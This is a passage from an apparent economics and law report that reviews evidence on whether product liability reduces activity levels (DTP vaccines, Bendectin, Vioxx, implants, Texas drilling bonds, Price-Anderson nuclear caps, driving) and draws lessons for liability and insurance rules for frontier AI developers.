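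The clearest example of liability reducing activity comes from DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). According to the Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), parents who blamed the vaccine for their children's disabilities filed nine suits against its manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped making the vaccine. The third, Lederle Laboratories, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine.

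Manning (1994), in *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines*, estimated the cost of liability by comparing the price of DTP with that of DT, a similar vaccine without the pertussis component that had prompted the suits. Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2009) report Manning's results in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*. In 1975, a dose of DTP cost 73 cents and a dose of DT 71 cents. By 1986, DTP cost $14.04 more than DT, and liability accounted for nearly 96% of DTP's price.

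Most of these suits were formally about the care manufacturers took. Parents could allege a manufacturing fault, an inadequate warning or a failure to provide a safer alternative. But manufacturers could not predict what juries would decide, so even careful ones had reason to raise prices or leave the market.

In 1986 Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, which moved most vaccine claims out of the ordinary courts. An injured person first asks a federal court for compensation and does not have to show that the vaccine was defective. If the injury appears on an official table and began within a set time, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it. A tax on each dose pays for the awards. In return, manufacturers are not liable for the side effects of a vaccine that they made properly and sold with proper warnings. In *Bruesewitz*, the Supreme Court held that this protection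 bars any claim that the vaccine should have been designed differently.

The tax, which began in 1988, was close to a charge for residual harm. For the first decade Congress set it from the estimated cost of each vaccine's injuries, so it was $4.56 on a dose of DTP and 6 cents on a dose of DT. In 1986, lawsuits had added about three times the later DTP tax to the price of a dose. The tax is only a rough measure of that harm, since the programme limits compensation for a death to $250,000. But in the base example, an overcharge of that size would cut deployment to three units and leave society worse off than under negligence, as a ceiling based on the same overestimate would.

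Prices fell after the reform. Philipson and colleagues report that DTP cost $21.26 in 1987 and $7.73 in 1995, including the tax. Lederle's prices were lower but followed the same pattern. The trade publication Pink Sheet quoted a company representative as saying that Lederle had cut its price from $11.40 to $5.41, before tax, because of the decline in lawsuits and the compensation programme.

Buyers still paid for expected injuries through the tax, so the episode is weak evidence for abolishing that charge. In 1998, Congress tied the tax less closely to risk by setting a flat rate of 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents. The tax was then $2.25 on a vaccine with a pertussis component and $1.50 on DT.

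Philipson and colleagues estimate that the lower price raised the social value of DTP sales by 29%. They assume that demand for vaccines responds to price as demand for drugs in general does. But states require children to have these vaccines before they start school, so demand probably responded less. In the earlier formula, k was high, and the price mainly changed who paid. The departure of manufacturers was more dangerous because it threatened the supply of the vaccine.

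Kim, Demir and colleagues (2023), in *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry*, compared the output of four childhood vaccines that the act covered with that of a group of other vaccines from 1980 to 1995. Output of each covered vaccine rose by about four million doses a year relative to the others, though the increase was clear only from 1989. Their estimates of the effect on prices and clinical trials were too imprecise to support a conclusion.

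The comparison is flawed because the act evidently also covered some of the other vaccines, the separate ones for measles, mumps and rubella. Philipson and colleagues list the act's tax on each of these. Doctors may also have switched from the separate vaccines to the combined one, which would make the reform look more effective than it was.

Kim and colleagues found that vaccine manufacturers responded more to an increase in customers who could pay than to protection from lawsuits. When Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, extended its coverage of hepatitis B and flu vaccines, manufacturers supplied up to 20 million more doses a year of each affected vaccine.

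### Bendectin and Vioxx

By 1980, as many as a quarter of pregnant women in the United States were taking Bendectin, a pill for nausea. Families sued the manufacturer, Merrell Dow, alleging that the drug caused birth defects, and the company stopped selling it in 1983. Birth defects did not become less common once women stopped taking the drug (Slaughter, *FDA approval of doxylamine pyridoxine therapy for use*), though they should have if the allegation had been right.

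The FDA concluded in 1983 and again in 1999 that the company had not withdrawn Bendectin for reasons of safety or effectiveness, according to *Maternal safety of the delayed-release doxylamine and pyridoxine combination*. In 2013 the agency approved an identical combination under another name. In 1993, when American women had already gone a decade without the drug, another Bendectin suit, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, led the Supreme Court to tell federal judges to screen scientific evidence for reliability.

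Some of them probably became sicker as a result. Slaughter reports that hospital admissions for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy rose from 7 per 1,000 live births in the late 1970s to 15 or 16 in the 1980s. The later period begins in 1981, before the withdrawal, so other causes may have contributed. Evidence from Canada, where the drug stayed on sale, is more persuasive. According to *The Leading Concerns of American Women with Nausea and Vomiting of Pregnancy*, admissions for severe cases tripled in the United States between 1983 and 1988 but showed no such trend in Canada. The size of the drug's benefit is still uncertain. Scientific American's *New Study Raises Concerns About Morning Sickness Drug* describes missing data and high dropout rates in an early trial.

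Liability reduced this activity to zero, although the evidence about birth defects did not justify any reduction. In the base example, if residual harm were zero, the developer should deploy nine units, which would produce welfare of 405. A mistaken charge of 90 or more per unit would make even the first unit unprofitable, and society would lose the whole 405.

Liability for the painkiller Vioxx came too late to restrain its sales. Merck began selling the drug in 1999. A large trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking an older painkiller. Sales still reached about $2.5 billion in 2003. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another trial found more heart attacks and strokes. The first jury verdict came in 2005. In November 2007, as Philipson and colleagues note, Merck agreed to a $4.85 billion settlement fund, equal to about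 two years of sales at the 2003 rate.

Late payment does not prove that liability had no effect, because a company that foresaw these lawsuits would have counted their cost from the start. But companies give less weight to distant costs. At a discount rate of 10%, damages due in eight years are worth a little under half their amount today. Unless courts added interest, a developer under strict liability in the base example would then treat a residual harm of 20 as about 9.3, and deploy 8.1 units instead of seven. If its managers expected to leave before the damages came due, they might ignore the harm.

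### Research, new products and suppliers

Liability can also affect how much companies invest in new products. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. At average liability costs, liability increased research and development spending as a share of sales by 15%. At very high costs, it reduced innovation.

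One explanation is that companies facing moderate liability look for safer designs, while companies facing very high liability give up. If so, the extra spending was partly an investment in care. A company that does more research does not necessarily sell more of a dangerous product. And because Viscusi and Moore compared different companies at one time, innovative firms may have had higher liability costs for other reasons.

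Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, studied a sudden change in liability. In the 1980s Vitek, a small company, was the leading American producer of jaw implants. Surgeons began to find that the implants broke up and damaged bone, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars in total from supplying it. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the 651 suits took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

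DuPont and other large suppliers stopped supplying manufacturers of permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant manufacturers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Galasso and Luo found that patents for implants fell by 36% relative to those for other medical devices. They excluded jaw and breast implants, the products at the centre of the litigation, so the fall occurred among devices such as heart valves and artificial joints. Applications to the FDA for the riskiest class of implants fell by about half.

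Foreign implant manufacturers had easier access to other suppliers, and their patenting fell much less. This suggests that the shortage of materials did more damage than any general loss of confidence in implants. Congress exempted material suppliers from most liability in 1998, and patenting recovered four or five years later. The study counts inventions and applications, not how many fewer patients received an implant.

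The episode also complicates the earlier point about companies that cannot pay. Vitek, whose implants failed, had few assets and kept selling until it collapsed. Its supplier, DuPont, could pay, so plaintiffs sued it and it withdrew. Liability therefore reduced the activity of a supplier that courts never found responsible, but came too late to restrain the company that designed the implant.

Galasso and Luo suggest that AI could follow the same pattern, because small start-ups build products on inputs from large companies. A frontier developer might refuse to serve a start-up that makes medical software, for example, if the start-up paid little for access and would go bankrupt after an accident. But the developer contributes far more to such a product than DuPont did to a jaw implant. It can also monitor how the start-up uses its model, so a court would have better reason to hold it responsible.

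A later study found a smaller and more temporary effect when patients sued the manufacturers themselves. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a major group of lawsuits, which lasted about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply to the FDA with a new product of the same type. Its competitors in that category also applied less often. But companies did not cut back on other types of device or file fewer patents, and applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. The devices they introduced during and after the suits were safer than earlier ones.

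This is the most encouraging evidence for people who want liability to restrain activity without stopping innovation. But fewer applications could also mean that companies kept selling their old devices for longer. Similarly, an AI developer that postponed a new model because of a lawsuit would release fewer models without necessarily serving fewer people.

### When doctors share the liability

Few studies of liability measure how much of a product people use. *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability* (Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues, 2014) is an exception, covering prescriptions for up to 1,227 drugs in every American state between 1997 and 2007. Some states limited the punitive damages drug manufacturers could face, and some limited what patients could recover from doctors for pain and suffering. Because states changed these limits at different times, the researchers could compare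 prescriptions before and after each change.

Greater liability for doctors reduced prescriptions by 15 to 19%. Greater liability for manufacturers increased prescriptions by more than 20% in states where doctors were also exposed to large claims. Helland and colleagues explain that a patient who sues a drug company often needs the doctor to testify that the company's warning was unclear. The more the patient can win from the company, the more reason her lawyer has to settle with the doctor for less, so the doctor has less to fear from prescribing the drug.

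The manufacturer does not offset this by charging more or giving better warnings in that state, because it sells nationally and one state's law has little effect on its total costs. In states that already protected doctors, greater manufacturer liability had no significant effect in the draft's main estimates. In the version Helland and colleagues published in 2020, prescriptions in those states appear to fall, as the ordinary theory predicts.

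For AI, the hospitals, banks and other businesses that decide how widely to use a model are the counterparts of doctors. If a state made developers pay more, and injured people therefore stopped suing these businesses, the businesses might use AI more freely. This is a particular risk for state-level proposals such as the ARCH Act. The risk is smaller in a state as large as California, where liability could noticeably change a developer's national costs. It disappears if plaintiffs do not need the business's testimony, for example because the developer's logs show what happened.

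### How approval controls activity

In the United States, regulation does more than lawsuits to control how many people take a new drug. A company needs the FDA's permission to begin testing a drug on people and its approval to sell it. Philipson and colleagues describe three stages of trials. The first usually involves 20 to 80 healthy volunteers, the second 100 to 130 patients, and the third more than 1,000. The number of people exposed to the drug therefore grows only as evidence about its safety accumulates.

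Approval also limits use, because the FDA approves a drug for particular conditions and the manufacturer may not advertise it for others. Doctors can still prescribe it for other conditions, and often do in cancer treatment, but insurers may refuse to pay. If new dangers emerge, a change to the official label can reduce demand. *Unpacking the effects of adverse regulatory events* estimates that drugs affected by such changes lose an average of $186 million over the rest of their effective patent life.

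FDA approval controls when mass use of a drug begins and what it is for, but does not normally limit how many patients may take the drug. Trials cannot detect every danger. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of missing it. If ten million people then take the drug, about 1,000 of them will have the side effect.

Philipson and colleagues argue that liability adds little once a regulator sets a demanding standard. Companies seldom run more trials than the FDA requires, so the threat of lawsuits raises prices without producing more testing. They conclude that the law should exempt companies from liability for matters the FDA already regulates.

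Philipson and colleagues address care but neglect activity levels. If a drug's price includes the expected harm that remains after testing, patients have a reason to avoid the drug when its benefit is small. Their model also assumes that patients do not know how risky the drug is, which is when such a price would be most useful. Their argument is stronger if doctors know the risks and prescribe accordingly. They also offer only qualitative evidence that vaccines remained as safe after the 1986 act.

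### Lawsuits after approval

When a regulator has approved a product, companies often argue that federal law pre-empts, or overrides, lawsuits under state law. The Supreme Court has reached different conclusions for different products. *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) concerned a musician who lost part of her arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a dangerous way. Wyeth, the manufacturer, argued that it could not be liable because the FDA had approved its warning. The court disagreed, six to three, because a brand-name manufacturer can strengthen a warning without waiting for the agency's permission.

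A generic manufacturer cannot strengthen its warning on its own, because its label must match the brand-name version. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the US Supreme Court therefore held that patients could not sue generic manufacturers under state law for failing to give a stronger warning. Generic drugs account for about nine in ten American prescriptions, so the decision removed one of the main liability risks from most of the industry's activity.

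*Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), a later case about a generic painkiller, came even closer to the question of activity levels. A lower court had reasoned that the manufacturer could obey both federal and state law by not selling the drug. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning because a company can always avoid a conflict between two laws by leaving the market, so pre-emption would mean very little. A claim like the one in *Lance v. Wyeth*, that a drug was too dangerous to sell, would therefore face a further obstacle if the drug were generic.

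Medical devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review have broader protection under *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). Galasso and Luo found that litigation over such devices declined after that decision.

If Congress set up a federal approval system for AI and gave approved models the protection that high-risk medical devices have, victims could seldom argue in court that a developer should have waited or never released the model. The regulator's decision would then be almost the only control. If Congress followed the approach in *Wyeth v. Levine*, victims could still sue over inadequate precautions, but careful developers would continue to ignore the harm that remains despite their precautions. A statute could combine approval with a compensation fund, as the vaccine act did, and charge for each unit of use.

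### What carries over to AI

The studies measure several kinds of activity, and each resembles a different decision by a frontier developer.

| Study | What it counts | Nearest AI decision | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viscusi and Moore | Research spending | Research and training | Higher at average liability costs; innovation falls at very high ones |
| Galasso and Luo on implants | Patents and applications for new devices | Building specialised products on a general model | Patents down 36% after suppliers became targets |
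| Galasso and Luo on litigation | Applications for new devices | Release | Down about 40% during lawsuits, then recovery |
| Kim and colleagues | Vaccine doses | Number of users | Up about four million a year for each covered vaccine after protection from suits |
| Helland and colleagues | Prescriptions | Use by businesses that deploy models | Up more than 20% where doctors share liability |

The evidence on how liability affects product releases is better than the evidence on how it affects the number of users. Only the last two studies count units of use, and neither tests what would happen if a national producer paid for residual harm. The fall in implant patents shows a decline in new products, not in the use of existing ones, so it does not prove that liability would reduce the number of people using AI.

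Drug companies also know much more about their risks than frontier AI developers do. A trial compares patients who take a drug with similar patients who do not, and medical records show who took the drug after the trial. A frontier developer can test a model's capabilities, but the harm also depends on criminals who change their methods when safeguards improve. Often no record will link a victim to the model. And because AI has no general equivalent of FDA approval, a model is often first tested on a large scale when it is released to the public.

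Vioxx was on sale for about five years, and major device litigation lasts about seven, but a frontier developer can replace a model in about five months. A lawsuit over one model could end after the developer had released a dozen successors. The suit could affect the developer's plans only if the developer expected similar claims about later models.

There is good evidence that liability can sharply reduce activity, even when courts are formally judging care. Two of three manufacturers abandoned the DTP vaccine, Merrell Dow abandoned Bendectin, and large suppliers abandoned permanent implants. These companies withdrew without needing a court to decide how much they should sell. If AI developers feared lawsuits as much, they too might withdraw services or delay releases under a negligence rule.

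But the same examples suggest that liability may reduce the wrong activity. A company stops selling a product when it expects lawsuits to cost more than the product earns, which can happen even if the product is safe. DuPont stopped supplying a material that earned it five cents per implant, while Merck kept selling a far more dangerous product that earned it billions. Vaccines also protect people who do not pay for them, so their manufacturers had less reason to stay in the market than was best for society. An AI developer might similarly close a free health service while expanding a profitable agent that poses a greater danger to strangers.

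The history of Bendectin suggests a way to tell whether this is happening. When a developer withdraws a service because of lawsuits, researchers could check whether the alleged injuries become less common and whether people who relied on it are worse off. A country where the service remains available would provide a comparison, as Canada did for Bendectin. If injuries fall only where the service was withdrawn, liability has probably reduced a harmful activity. If they continue at the same rate in both places, the service was probably not causing many of them, unless its former users switched to something equally dangerous.

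## What hazardous industries and driving show

Pollution and accidents are better evidence on liability to strangers than drugs are, because patients choose to take a drug, while people who live near a chemical plant or an oil well seldom choose its risks. These neighbors are more like a hospital attacked with the help of an AI model it never bought. Many of the companies that cause pollution and accidents also have far less money than they would need to pay for the harm they can do.

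### Toxic spills under state strict liability

The federal Superfund law of 1980 makes polluters pay to clean up the most dangerous waste sites in the United States, whether or not they were careless. States have similar laws for less serious sites, some of which impose strict liability while others require proof of negligence. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) used this difference to study accidental releases of pollution and found that strict liability made them less frequent and less severe.

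An earlier version, Alberini and Austin (1999), shows how much such a comparison can depend on the statistical method. Twenty-seven states had strict liability in 1987, and forty had it by 1995. In a simple comparison over those years, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries from chemical spills as similar states with negligence rules. Allowing for permanent differences between states reduced the gap to about 40%. But states with many serious spills were the most likely to adopt strict liability. Once Alberini and Austin modelled that decision, strict liability appeared to cut injuries by about half.

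The reversal depends partly on using a state's past spills to predict whether it would adopt strict liability. Past spills probably also predict future spills whatever the law, so the estimate of a half is not very reliable. The estimate based only on states with strict liability is smaller, with injuries taking about five years to fall by 10%.

Neither figure measures activity. Alberini and Austin held constant the number of factories and mines in each state and the amount of hazardous waste produced there, so they estimated the harm from a given amount of industry, which depends mostly on how much care firms take. If strict liability had closed a tenth of a state's chemical plants, their results would not have shown the benefit.

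Alberini and Austin did find signs that risky work had moved. In states with strict liability, a 1% increase in the number of small factories was associated with 1.24% more injuries, while the number of larger factories made no difference. In states with negligence rules, injuries were associated with larger factories instead. They suggest that big companies facing strict liability passed their riskiest processes to small ones, which had less to lose. The 2002 version adds that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown, so existing ones may have taken on more dangerous work.

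### Giving the dangerous work to someone else

Alberini and Austin recount one such case, which became notorious. In 1973, Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The government fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was by then worth $32 and never paid.

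Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for the same behaviour across the American economy. They studied hazards that make workers ill many years after exposure, which gives a company time to move the work elsewhere or close before anyone sues. Their statistical analysis covers the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980. In a later chapter with the same title, they link changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors. Other economists usually cite the effect as an increase of about 20% in the number of small corporations.

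We can't tell from a count of small firms whether the total amount of hazardous work rose or fell. Companies also had a reason besides liability to move dangerous jobs to small firms, because Congress created a federal workplace safety agency in 1970 and small employers could expect fewer inspections. The study is good evidence that hazardous work moved to small firms, but weaker evidence that liability caused the move.

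### Texas makes its drillers carry insurance

Texas provides the best evidence on what happens when companies can no longer escape liability by going bankrupt. A 2001 law required every oil and gas producer to post a bond, which works much like insurance against environmental damage that the producer cannot pay for. Insurers set the price according to a driller's finances and safety record (American Economic Association, *Risky business*, 2019). The rule took effect in March 2002, but each company had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence, in a month assigned by the state regulator. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could therefore compare companies that already needed a bond with similar companies that did not yet need one.

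Many small producers left. The exit rate rose by five to seven percentage points from a base of about 10%, according to Boomhower's online appendix. Among the smallest fifth of companies, 28% left in the year from March 2002, compared with 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at 7%. Companies in the smallest four-fifths cut their output by about 5% when the bond began to apply to them, but not when they renewed their licences in other years.

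Environmental harm fell much more. Departing companies left 65% fewer orphan wells, which are wells abandoned without being sealed, per lease they had operated. Violations of water protection rules fell by 25% per lease. Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana for comparison. The figures for violations and blowouts are less certain because they compare the whole state before and after June 2001 and do not use the staggered deadlines.

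All three are rates, so the improvement did not come from drilling less. Some of it came from companies taking more care, and some came because the small drillers with the worst records left and larger, cleaner companies took over their wells. The companies that left changed their activity levels, but Texas as a whole had about the same amount of drilling, done by more careful companies.

Total output can hardly have changed. By the cut-offs in Boomhower's appendix, the smallest four-fifths of companies, about 6,600 in all, together produced at most the equivalent of about 96 million barrels of oil a year, not much more than the 87 million from the largest single company. A 5% cut in their output would therefore be less than five million barrels, and larger companies took over most of what the small ones gave up. Boomhower does find that some high-cost production ended altogether, and that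 this production may have been doing more harm than good.

The base example gives a similar result. Under strict liability, a developer that can pay for only 30% of the harm it causes takes no care and deploys 8.8 units. If it has to insure the rest at a fair price, it takes care and deploys 7 units. Deployment falls by 20%, but expected harm falls by 60%, from 352 to 140, mainly because each unit is safer.

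The bonds were also small. A company with 99 wells could comply by posting a $50,000 bond, or about $500 a well, but sealing one well often costs tens of thousands of dollars. In April 2026, Inside Climate News reported that Texas had a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells.

Companies can still sell nearly exhausted wells. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, finds that wells earning little revenue are the most likely to be sold, and that they tend to go to companies with little revenue of their own. According to the NBER's summary of the work, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, about 8% of wells in four large producing states change operator in a typical year. Michigan's Ford School, where Hausman works, reports that a recently transferred well is five percentage points less likely to be sealed. Buyers may sometimes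 have lower operating costs. But transferred wells go on producing similar amounts, so a sale leaves the level of activity about the same and makes it less likely that anyone will pay for the damage.

### When parent companies became safer from lawsuits

In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company liable for an insolvent subsidiary's cleanup costs. Until then, federal courts in some parts of the country had held parents liable if they controlled the subsidiary or merely could have, while courts elsewhere already used a narrower test. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel 2021) uses government records of toxic emissions to compare factories in the two sets of regions before and after the decision. Because the decision made liability easier to escape, the study is roughly the reverse of the Texas experiment.

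In Akey and Appel's 2020 draft, which covers 6,953 parent companies, factories whose parents had gained protection put 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground over the next five years. They also became 15% to 17% less likely to change their production processes in ways that prevent pollution. Their output and number of employees did not change measurably. The increase in pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries that were already short of money, as the earlier analysis of companies that cannot pay would predict.

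Akey and Appel's study separates care from activity more clearly than any other study of a hazardous industry discussed here, and the whole effect is on care. They think this is because the cost of preventing or cleaning up ground pollution is often fixed. A fixed cost does not rise with each extra unit a factory makes, so a company that saves it has no reason to produce more.

Liability may still affect output. *Bestfoods* mattered only if a subsidiary went bankrupt with an unpaid cleanup bill, so it barely changed most factories' expected production costs. In the base example, cutting the charge from 20 to 19 per unit would raise deployment from 7 units to 7.1, an increase that a statistical study could easily miss.

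### Nuclear power, where the government wanted more activity

The US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to limit what electricity companies and reactor manufacturers could owe for a nuclear accident, because these companies were unwilling to risk ruin. In 2024 it extended the act to the end of 2065.

| Layer | Who pays | Current amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers, under a policy that each large reactor site must carry | $500 million |
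| Second | The owners of all large reactors, after a serious accident at any one of them | About $158 million per reactor, plus up to 5% for legal costs, at no more than about $25 million a year |
| Beyond the cap | Nobody automatically; Congress has undertaken to consider further compensation | Not fixed |

With about 95 reactors in the scheme, the first two layers come to roughly $16 billion. After a serious release of radiation, the operator must waive any defence based on having taken care, which makes it close to strictly liable up to the cap. Japan's government has estimated the total cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 23 trillion yen, around $150 billion, although this includes dismantling the reactors, which the American cap does not cover.

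The cap is an implicit subsidy, because operators do not pay for expected harm above it. Estimates of its value vary widely. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell (1990) inferred the chance of a large accident from insurance premiums and valued the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, and about $22 million after Congress raised the cap in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected the calculation and reduced the later figure to $2.3 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000.

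A typical large reactor generates nearly eight million megawatt-hours a year. The subsidy is therefore worth between 8 cents and $2.80 per megawatt-hour, on electricity that usually sells for tens of dollars. Even the highest of the later estimates looks too small for the industry's existence to depend on it. Yet in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted a finding that two planned power stations would probably not have been completed without the act.

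Both may be true, because a company's managers and lenders may refuse to accept even a tiny chance of losing everything, however low its average cost. Or the industry may have exaggerated its fears to obtain protection. Removing the cap would not ensure that an operator paid for all the damage, because it could still go bankrupt.

It is hard to tell from the industry's history how much the cap mattered. The industry grew in the 1960s with the cap in force, but American utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the end of the century, when the cap still applied. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, interest rates were high, and the federal government tightened its licensing requirements after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

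Comparisons with other countries don't settle whether limiting liability leads to more reactors. Germany and Japan put no limit on what operators owe, and both built dozens of reactors. But an operator can lose no more than it owns, and after Fukushima the Japanese state lent the plant's operator the money to compensate victims. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 because a statute required it, not because of damages. In both countries, the government's decisions about how much nuclear power it wanted probably mattered more than the liability rule.

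### Price-Anderson as a model for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes similar rules for frontier AI developers. Developers would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Nobody else would be liable for those events, and developers would have to buy insurance.

The proposal would affect scale partly by correcting developers' optimism about risk. Trout argues that the most successful developers are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the danger. In the base example, a developer under strict liability that believes its residual harm is 5 per unit deploys 8.5 units. If an insurer charges it the true figure of 20 per unit, it deploys 7. Trout also notes that insurers tend to charge extra for uncertainty. A premium of 30 per unit would cut deployment to 6 units, at a loss of 5.

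Trout expects insurers to act as inspectors too. Nuclear insurers send engineers to examine plants, and the industry's own safety institute once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by taking its warnings to the board and the federal regulator. Insurers often neglect this kind of work because their competitors could copy the results. He thinks this problem would not arise with AI, because catastrophic risks are so large that insurers would have to pool their money and stop competing.

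In arguing for a cap, Trout expects that setting it far above $200 billion would not make developers more careful and would produce "simply lower activity levels". He considers this a drawback because of the benefits that developers cannot charge for, but lower activity is also the main advantage of strict liability over negligence. If a cap reduces the developer's expected payments in the base example from 20 to 12 per unit, the developer deploys 7.8 units instead of 7. That is the right number if each unit brings outsiders a benefit of 8, and too many if the benefit is smaller.

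If the developer were the only party liable, the businesses that use its models could also become less restrained. They would have a reason to limit risky uses only if the developer charged more for those uses, which a flat subscription would not do.

The nuclear pool would be difficult to copy for AI, because it spreads the cost of an accident over about 95 reactors. If five developers had to raise $200 billion after a disaster, each would owe $40 billion, probably just as investors were abandoning the industry. An inspector's report on a reactor also remains useful for years, because the reactor stays in one place and changes little over decades, whereas a report on a frontier model could be out of date in months.

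In a companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort for risks too large for any private insurer. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff question whether insurers would do much to make AI safer. They point to cyber insurance, which they think has done little to improve security. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Similarly, in 1957 private insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage from a nuclear reactor. Congress promised public money, which encouraged nuclear power, when it could have let the shortage of insurance hold the industry back.

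### What one more driver costs everyone else

Driving is the standard example in the theory of activity levels, and economists have measured it better than they have measured any hazardous industry. Carbonara and colleagues note that someone who drives 10,000 miles a year is about ten times as likely to have an accident as someone who drives 1,000.

Aaron Edlin and Pinar Karaca-Mandic (2006), in *The Accident Externality from Driving*, estimated what an additional driver costs other people. They compared changes in insurance costs in American states from 1987 to 1995 with changes in traffic density. In California, one more typical driver raised other drivers' combined insurance costs by $1,725 to $3,239 a year. In states with little traffic, the effect was small.

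Even a careful driver can raise other people's accident costs, because many accidents require two cars. If collisions depend on how many pairs of cars can meet, total accident costs rise with the square of the number of cars, N, and can be written as cN², where c is a constant. Each driver bears an average of cN, but adding one more driver raises the total by about 2cN, so half of the increase falls on other people. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic calculated that a tax equal to this external cost would have raised $66 billion a year in California and more than $220 billion nationally.

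Their study is the clearest measurement of how activity produces harm, but it does not show that liability reduces activity. In the earlier formula, it helps estimate r, the residual harm, but not k, which describes how quickly the value of further driving falls.

Insurance priced by the mile gives some idea of k. Most drivers pay about the same premium however far they drive, so an extra trip adds almost nothing to it. Jason Bordoff and Pascal Noel (2008), in *Pay-As-You-Drive Auto Insurance*, predicted that charging everyone by the mile would cut driving by 8%. Brice Nichols and Kara Kockelman (2014) predicted a cut of only 2.7%. Both figures come from simulations based on how people respond to other driving costs, such as fuel. Data on people who already have per-mile policies would exaggerate the effect, because those policies appeal most to people who drive little anyway.

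If these predictions are roughly right, demand for driving is much less responsive to price than demand for AI in the base example, where charging for residual harm cuts deployment by 22%. Nobody knows which case better describes demand for a frontier developer's models. A business that has rebuilt its work around a model may be as reluctant to give it up as a commuter is to give up a car.

Monitoring can change how carefully people drive as well as how far. In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman (2021) studied drivers who let an insurer track them in return for a possible discount. The drivers became about 30% safer while they were monitored. Attributing such a programme's lower accident costs to reduced mileage would therefore confuse greater care with less activity.

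In the 1970s, some states adopted no-fault laws, under which people injured in a crash claim from their own insurer and can sue the other driver only if the injury is serious. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) estimated that the reduction in liability increased traffic deaths by about 6%. David Loughran (2001), at RAND, found no significant effect on fatal accidents. Even if Cohen and Dehejia are right, more deaths could mean that people drove less carefully, drove more, or both. Extra driving is the less likely explanation, because drivers' premiums depended little on mileage before or after the change.

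Insurance can therefore remove the effect of strict liability on scale. A developer with a fixed yearly premium would pay the same for eight units as for seven, just as a motorist with a fixed premium pays no more for an extra trip, so liability would give the developer no reason to stop at seven.

### From thousands of drillers to a few developers

The table brings together the evidence on who does the risky work and how much of it they do.

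| Evidence | Change studied | Total activity | Who carried it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberini and Austin | State strict liability for pollution | Not measured | Probably riskier work in small firms |
| Ringleb and Wiggins | Heavier liability for slow-developing diseases | Not measured | More small firms |
| Boomhower | Compulsory bonds for drillers | Slightly lower at most | Larger, cleaner firms |
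| Armitage and colleagues | Sale of wells near the end of their lives | Similar output from transferred wells | Firms with less revenue |
| Akey and Appel | Weaker liability for parent companies | No measurable change | The same factories |

None of these studies shows that stricter liability greatly reduced an industry's total output, and only Boomhower's shows any reduction. Three of the five suggest that dangerous work moved to companies less able to pay. In Texas it moved to companies better able to pay, because the law required even the smallest driller to carry a bond. Whether liability moves an activity to poorer companies seems to depend less on the standard of fault than on whether those companies have to prove they can pay.

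This evidence is a weak basis for predicting whether strict liability would make frontier developers train or deploy much less. Two of the studies did not measure total activity, and in the others the change in expected cost was often small compared with the value of what the companies produced.

Frontier training is harder to hand over to small companies than pesticide production, because a company that can afford a training run has a great deal to lose. Deployment is easier to hand over, since a developer could leave its riskiest business, such as running agents with little supervision, to small companies that buy access to its models. If that were happening, total use would keep growing while more of it passed through new firms with few assets, some founded by the developer's former employees.

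The largest Texas drillers could already pay for a leaking well, and they barely reacted to the bond. But a large enough catastrophe would cost more than any AI developer could pay, as a leaking well can for the smallest drillers. A similar requirement to insure against catastrophe could therefore affect even the richest developers.

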